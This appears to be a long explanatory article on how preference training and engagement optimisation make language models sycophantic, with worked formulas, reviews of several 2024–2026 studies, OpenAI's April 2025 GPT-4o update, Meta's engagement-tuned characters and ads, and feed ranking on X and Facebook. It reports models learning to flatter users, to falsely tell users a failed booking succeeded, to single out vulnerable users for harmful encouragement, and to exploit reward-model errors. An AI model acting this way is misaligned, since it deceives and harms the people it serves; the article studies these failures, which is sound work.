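Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers agree with the false belief, that every agreeing answer scores 0.5, and that every correcting answer scores 0. At β = 2, the formula multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^1, or 2.72, and leaves the weight of each correcting answer unchanged. The agreeing answers now have a total weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and the correcting answers have 0.70, so the agreeing answers make up 54% of the total. At β = 4, the multiplier is 7.39 and the share is 76%. At β = 8,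 the share is 96%.

In all three cases, the trained model agrees more often than the base model, but its rate of agreement exceeds the 62% rate at which raters prefer agreement only when β is above about 2.7. The formula doesn't cap the share at 62%, because the raters' preference affects only the scores, and β determines how far training shifts the model towards higher-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any trait g, such as agreement or length:

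change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers, and it is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to get larger weights. The result follows because the new average of g is the base model's average of g × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Since Z is the base model's average of e^(β × reward), subtracting the old average of g gives a fraction with denominator Z. Its numerator is the average of g × e^(β × reward) minus the product of the averages of g and e^(β × reward), which is their covariance.

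If an answer either has the trait or lacks it, this becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base model's answers that have the trait, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example at β = 2, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

Because of the factor p × (1 − p), a model that almost never agrees with a false belief barely changes. If only one answer in a thousand agrees at the start, the same reward gap raises the share to 0.27% at β = 2 and 0.73% at β = 4. Training of this kind only reweights answers that the base model already gives, so a model that strongly favours the right answer has few agreeing answers to promote. This protection would fail at a high enough β, since agreement has still grown sevenfold at β = 4 and would reach half of all answers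 at a β of about 14.

When optimisation is weak (β is small), agreement changes by approximately β × p × (1 − p) × the reward gap, so it rises if the gap is positive and falls if the gap is negative.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

In practice, agreeing answers don't all get the same score. The reward gap is the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers, so it depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, the gap equals the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Agreeing answers can therefore score lower on average even if raters slightly prefer them in most pairs, because raters may strongly prefer the correcting answer in the few that remain.

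Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons, however large that majority is. For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 0.5% of the time. Agreement still wins 56% of comparisons overall. But the dangerous answers score −5.3 relative to the correction, which pulls the average score for agreement down to −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement less frequent.

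In this example the reversal doesn't last. Above a β of about 0.1, the dangerous answers have lost so much weight that the harmless-looking ones dominate, and agreement rises again. At β = 2, agreement reaches 51%, slightly less than in the simple example.

The result of strong optimisation depends mainly on the best answers of each kind. In the earlier case, every agreeing answer scored 0.5. If one correction in a hundred is now so clear and well put that it scores 3, it beats an agreeing answer 92% of the time. Such corrections are too rare to change the averages much, and agreement still wins about 62% of comparisons. The share of agreeing answers rises to 37% at β = 1, then falls to 19% at β = 2 and to less than 1% at β = 4. Similarly, a few exceptionally appealing agreeing answers can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average score.

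Raters' choices may also not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which one answer beats a second 41% of the time and the second beats a third 5.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first should then beat the third about 4% of the time, but here it does so 12.6% of the time. These raters lean towards agreement by the log-odds measure, but the best-fitting scores favour correction. A positive reward gap is guaranteed only if the raters' lean is large enough to outweigh the model's errors in fitting their choices.

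### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three open reward models trained on human comparisons, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

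For each question, the researchers used different instructions to get 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones from a language model. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, with similar results for all three reward models. A reward model can therefore favour correction on most questions and still push a language model towards agreeing when it should correct on a large minority of them.

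Part of the gap may come from style. The instructions for agreeing answers were to support the user's stance, which probably made these answers more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Not every question contained a real mistake either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they used best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and N plays a role similar to that of β. The exact result has the same form as before:

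change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

where U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. If 30% of answers agree and all of them score higher than every correction, the program returns an agreeing answer unless all N answers are corrections. The chance of agreement is then 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 94% for eight. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a tiny reward gap can have as much effect as a large one if the scores of the two groups don't overlap.

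As N increased in best-of-N sampling, agreement with the user's mistake rose on questions with a positive reward gap and fell on questions with a negative gap, as predicted. Some of this was expected because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. But the researchers measured the gaps on answers from a different language model, so the gaps were not just a property of the answers being picked.

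They also compared one language model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This is only one comparison, but OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that flattered users also points to training on preference signals as a cause.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward so that training can't increase sycophancy. They require the trained model to agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. Among the models that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary RLHF would produce, to keep as many of the other effects of training as possible.

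There is exactly one such model, and developers could in principle get it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The agreement penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the simple example, m₁ is e^(0.5β) and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β. Agreeing and correcting answers then have the same score, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with one excellent correction in a hundred, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where ordinary training already reduces agreement.

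The penalty only prevents agreement from rising, so a base model that endorses false beliefs 30% of the time will go on doing so. Calculating a separate penalty for each question would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all of them. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some questions if it fell on others.

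To penalize a model for agreeing with false beliefs, a developer would need to know which questions contain them, because a penalty on all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as accepting the premise of a loaded question. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

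Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It remains unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested a different reward in training, calculated from the model's own answers without human labels. This reward reduced sycophancy on one dataset, but it would preserve any errors in the model's own beliefs.

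### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training stops short of the optimum or exploits errors in the reward. The derivation also treats each question separately, as if raters had compared agreeing and correcting answers to each one. Real models have to generalise from comparisons that mostly concern something else.

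In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, a newer OLMo model whose intermediate versions are also public. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with phrases such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy score was the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

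The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Yet the preference data did not favour agreement. According to an AI judge, 5.93% of the preferred answers agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one of two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

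Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the developers had marked an answer from Qwen3-32B as preferred and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, without judging the individual answers. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

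They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models in these families were often more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect differences in size or ability. But ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, which suggests the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

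The effect doesn't seem to come from a small group of bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most closely related to the behaviour did not reduce it, and a random 75,000 pairs from the Qwen data produced the full effect. But preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In another open model, Tülu 3 8B, sycophancy fell slightly during the official DPO stage, for which GPT had judged answers from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

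The covariance theorem still applies to whatever reward a model ends up pursuing. But in this case a bias in the comparisons doesn't explain the reward gap, because the model came to favour giving way under pressure even though its training data hardly ever showed this. An increase in sycophancy after preference training therefore doesn't prove that anyone preferred sycophantic answers. Blank and colleagues tested only one kind of sycophancy and trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. They recommend taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

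## Training language models on users' reactions

Companies pay raters for every comparison, but users react to a chatbot's answers for free. When a developer trains a model on these reactions, the users judging the answers are the same people the model may be flattering, persuading or selling something to.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Unlike a rater, a user usually sees only one answer and either presses the thumbs-up button or doesn't. A developer can still score answers by training a classifier to predict the reaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The classifier takes the conversation and the newest answer and estimates the probability that the user will, for example, give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. If one kind of answer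 gets a thumbs-up from 4% of users and another from 6%, the second kind scores higher, even though almost everyone ignored the button.

Clicks on advertisements are easier to turn into comparisons because advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture and target audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs of such texts, marking the one with the higher click rate as the winner. Each text's click rate was in effect a rating by thousands of people who didn't know they were giving one.

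Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' reactions can exploit the weaknesses of particular people as well as common ones, because a user's messages reveal their opinions, moods and worries. In paid rating, a model normally has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common. The difference is smaller when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

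Users also have more at stake than someone judging a stranger's question, and they often react before they have tried the advice. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the user's claim and by 16.3 points when a lot did. Among HH-RLHF crowdworkers, the preference fell from 12.5 points when little depended on the claim to 2.9 when a lot did. The difference is consistent with people wanting reassurance most when a question matters to them personally, but the two groups also asked different questions of different models.

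### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

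OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

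A small change in the weights of the reward signals can make training favour agreement over correction. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 3 points above the correction. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the thumbs signal 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% and 30%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

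The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got it with those of other users. A/B tests of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. The company released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

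Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The longer account is more tentative. It gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed, and it reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is good evidence that tests based on users' approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy the thumbs signal caused.

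OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to invite volunteers to try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Do models affirm users 49% more often than people do?

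Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the most prominent study of how flattery affects users, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

Its best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The number is a difference in percentage points, and the ratio is much larger. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misreported it as a ratio, describing a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's point of view.

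The team's earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts for 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among human replies that took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do, 39% endorsed it. The models' endorsement rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate. The gap is 48 percentage points (the published paper gives both 48 and 49). A relative increase of 49% would put the models' average at only 58%.

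However, most replies took no clear position, and the researchers left these out because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Across all replies, people explicitly endorsed the user's action 12% of the time and the models 25% on average. The models still did so twice as often, but the gap falls to 13 points. No model openly disapproved in more than about 7% of its replies, compared with 19% for people.

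The study's other two sets of questions are less useful for comparing models with people. One consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. But the researchers chose only posts where the top comment blamed the poster, so the human rate was zero by design, and a second group of people would probably have disagreed with some of those verdicts too. The other set, which has no human replies, consists of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

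The human advice came mostly from highly rated Reddit comments, and strangers on Reddit may be blunter than friends. Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, raised this problem in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably leads to sycophancy, but doubts that such comments represent real social life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng writes (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic.

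Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. Because many users regard AI as a neutral outsider, they had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict. Judgments from online crowdworkers had led to the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues agree that it is still unknown whether a user's friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

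### What flattery does to the people who rate it

In the first two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, such as sharing news of a pregnancy and upsetting a sister-in-law who had just had a miscarriage. In all four, Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about the conflict, and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified or unjustified.

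The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

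Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic case. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human reliably changed either score. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

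People still rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained a model on such ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference between the groups may come from the disapproval. The researchers told the disapproving chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, in which some were probably in the right. Approval may have made people too sure of themselves, but unearned criticism may also have made others apologise needlessly. People would also understandably rather return to a chatbot that hasn't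 condemned them. Cheng and colleagues note that a neutral condition would be hard to design because people often take a neutral reply as approval. They also measured only what people said about using the model again, not whether they came back.

### Learning which users to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues asked what a model would learn if only some users rewarded harmful answers. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and in most settings used the original version of the model to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's answers thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to compare.

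Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users wanted support for a bad plan, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that kept failing. The users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had worked.

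The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else proper advice. If the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice, a model that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, but it can please all of them by giving each group the response it prefers. The vulnerable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result did not depend on this hint.

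Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores on these tests did not change, presumably because the people in the tests didn't resemble that 2%. Adding standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

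The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common such users are. Real feedback is also harder to learn from. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions so noisy, even after heavy filtering, that they relied mainly on paid annotators. Williams and colleagues simulated their users partly because testing such a model on people would raise ethical problems. They cite an experiment by Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human judges about factual questions and computer code. Those judges were outside evaluators rather than users, so the experiment could not test whether models learn to single out vulnerable users.

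### How newer models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured sycophancy in 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each containing a claim the model should not simply accept. The sycophancy score is the share of replies that endorsed the claim, or failed to challenge it, when it needed correcting.

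The scores ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models scored close to zero, which shows that a chatbot can be built to largely avoid sycophancy on this test. The rates are weak evidence of how often sycophancy happens in everyday use, because the messages used flattery, hostility, emotional pressure and other tactics to provoke agreement. Companies have also since released newer models. On average, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it, so they may be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

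The study also partly follows up Williams and colleagues' experiment by testing what happens when a model has more information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to the presence of personal details. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the combined rise was only 2.4 points.

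This matters for chatbots that remember their users. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. But the experiment used invented people, and it doesn't show that the models learned to adapt in this way from users' feedback.

Sycophancy can increase without any feedback from users, so a high sycophancy score alone cannot show that a company trained its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. Some judges' instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, while others emphasised its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness, which another model had written, rewarded answers that "validate their views". After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models whose judges emphasised the values and 36.9% in models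 whose judges emphasised the opposites. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement, and 20 random values had no consistent effect.

### Training for longer conversations and more clicks

Engagement was the stated goal for Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth). Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, the researchers released eight new versions and tested each for a week against its predecessor. Seven did better, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

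The main reward came from a model that predicted the choices of paid annotators, who had ranked answers by how engaging they were. Users' reactions played a secondary role. The team used predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations to help choose which answers to use as training examples. Unlike in ordinary paid rating, the annotators stood in for users whom the company wanted to keep talking.

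Such training can also reduce the engagement it is meant to increase, as happened with one version, V12. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than that of any successful version. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. Real users' depth of engagement with the characters then fell by 2.9%. V12 had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated. The team has since treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

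That limit protects engagement, and it would not catch flattery that users enjoy. The main traits the team monitored in the answers included length, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, but not sycophancy. The gains in engagement might therefore reflect better conversation, more flattery or both.

In advertising, advertisers use the model and their audience reacts to the text. An advertiser writes a text, Meta's model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to show to Facebook users. Jiang and colleagues trained their model, AdLlama, to write variations that their reward model predicted would attract clicks. They subtracted points for length because AdLlama otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

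A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 3% to 3.2%. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

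The study's main outcomes were clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations. These don't measure whether AdLlama's texts were accurate, created false urgency or played on people's fears, or whether people were glad they had clicked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on. Even purchases would measure the advertiser's gain rather than whether customers got what the text had promised. Advertisers could reject or edit misleading suggestions, but they also profit from clicks.

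### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did check how training affected the truthfulness of the texts. They had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, which the table below covers, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

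GPT-4o checked the texts for faults before and after training. The figures are percentages of texts with each fault.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Campaign statement uses populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
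| Post contains disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Most of the faults became more common, but usually by only a percentage point or two. The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the paper's summary is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test with 1,024 news stories. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, and the simulated audience still preferred them to the old ones slightly more than half the time, so gaining this audience's approval didn't require more disinformation.

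The summary also overstates how closely success with an audience is tied to harmful content. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation, but the gain belongs to Llama trained with the second method and the rise to Qwen trained only on the winners. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under both methods, but those it wrote after training on the winners alone beat the old pitches only 50.08% of the time, so misleading content increased with almost no gain in success. Further training of any kind might have made Qwen less careful. Testing a version trained on randomly chosen texts would help to separate this from the effect of the audience's choices.

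A simulated audience may also reward things that people would not. El and Zou tested this only for Llama's sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The figure was 55.9% with GPT-4o mini as the simulated audience, so it predicted the overall appeal of these pitches well. But participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy the product, so their answers show that training made the pitches more persuasive, not that the false claims persuaded them.

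## How ranking by engagement selects hostile content

El and Zou rewarded models for writing text that a simulated audience preferred. A social media feed instead selects from posts that people have already written, of which there are far more than anyone can read. A post may reach the top because the ranking system predicts that people will react angrily to it.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

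X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has described the steps that produce its main feed, "For You". The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest are posts by strangers that resemble what the user has reacted to before. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts by authors the user has blocked. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, pausing on it or reporting it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

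score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Actions that suggest dislike, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history the network uses for later predictions.

In spring 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish the weights it gives each type of engagement when ranking posts, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes.

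Suppose a user might see either of two posts, one provoking and one pleasant. The chances below are invented, and the scores use only the 2023 weights for replies and likes.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking | 2% | 1% | 0.02 × 13.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| Pleasant | 0.2% | 10% | 0.002 × 13.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.077 |

The pleasant post would get more than three times as many reactions, but the provoking one scores 3.6 times as high and is ranked first. At these probabilities, the provoking post ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than five likes. The score doesn't depend on what a reply says, so an insult adds as much as a thank-you.

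Narayanan points out that the full formula also gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested in this tweet", which could push the provoking post back down. But someone who stays to argue may never press the button. The scores only put posts in order, so a score 3.6 times as high doesn't mean 3.6 times as many readers.

Twitter soon changed the weights. According to a reading of the first version quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice as many as under the revised weights. X published new code on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk had promised to do so every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May 2026 release lists the predicted actions and which kinds have negative weights, but not the numbers. Glitchwire's *X open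 sources its algorithm again* notes that the current weight of a reply is therefore unknown. The example above shows how the 2023 formula worked and may not describe today's feed.

Even without the numbers, we can see that X now predicts whether a user will pause on a post. The 2023 formula apparently made no such predictions, which Narayanan welcomed because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to like or share.

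### How likes can favour extreme posts

Likes and shares can push hostile posts up a ranking, as replies can, even if people only like what they agree with. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks news items by their clicks plus their likes and shares, with each like or share counting as η clicks. People in the model click mostly on items that seem to fit their views, and those with extreme views are the most likely to like or share what they have read.

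Suppose 100 moderate readers click on a balanced article and 10 of them like it, while 20 committed partisans click on an extreme article and 16 of them like it. If a like counts for 10 clicks, the balanced article leads by 200 to 180. If a like counts for 20 clicks, the extreme article leads by 340 to 300. Readers also click more on whatever is at the top, so a small lead tends to grow. In a model of this kind of ranking, giving likes more weight increases engagement but also makes the news people read more polarised and less accurate.

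In 2018, Facebook began giving more weight to shares and reactions when ranking posts. Germano and colleagues compared surveys from Italy and the United States from before and after the change. People who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not. The groups may have diverged for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

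### When more engagement makes users worse off

A ranking formula treats each reaction as a sign that the user wants more of the same. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this inference can fail even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

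Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare. Each post has an average value v to the reflective self, and reading it means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it wants to leave, but after every post the impulsive self has a probability p of carrying on to the next one without thinking. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

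The reflective self wants to read 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) posts, which cost time and give nothing back. This gives

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can observe the number of posts read but not the net benefit. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants to read five posts on an average visit. The table shows what happens when the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

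| Moreishness (p) | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises steadily until p is about 0.91. Above that, a visit would do the user more harm than good on average, and the reflective self, knowing this, stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts. A platform that raised p step by step and measured only the length of visits would see visits get longer until the user quit.

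Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 0.9 and p at zero, the user reads ten posts on average and gains 20. With q still at 0.8 and p at about 0.83, the user reads the same average number of posts but gains only 5.

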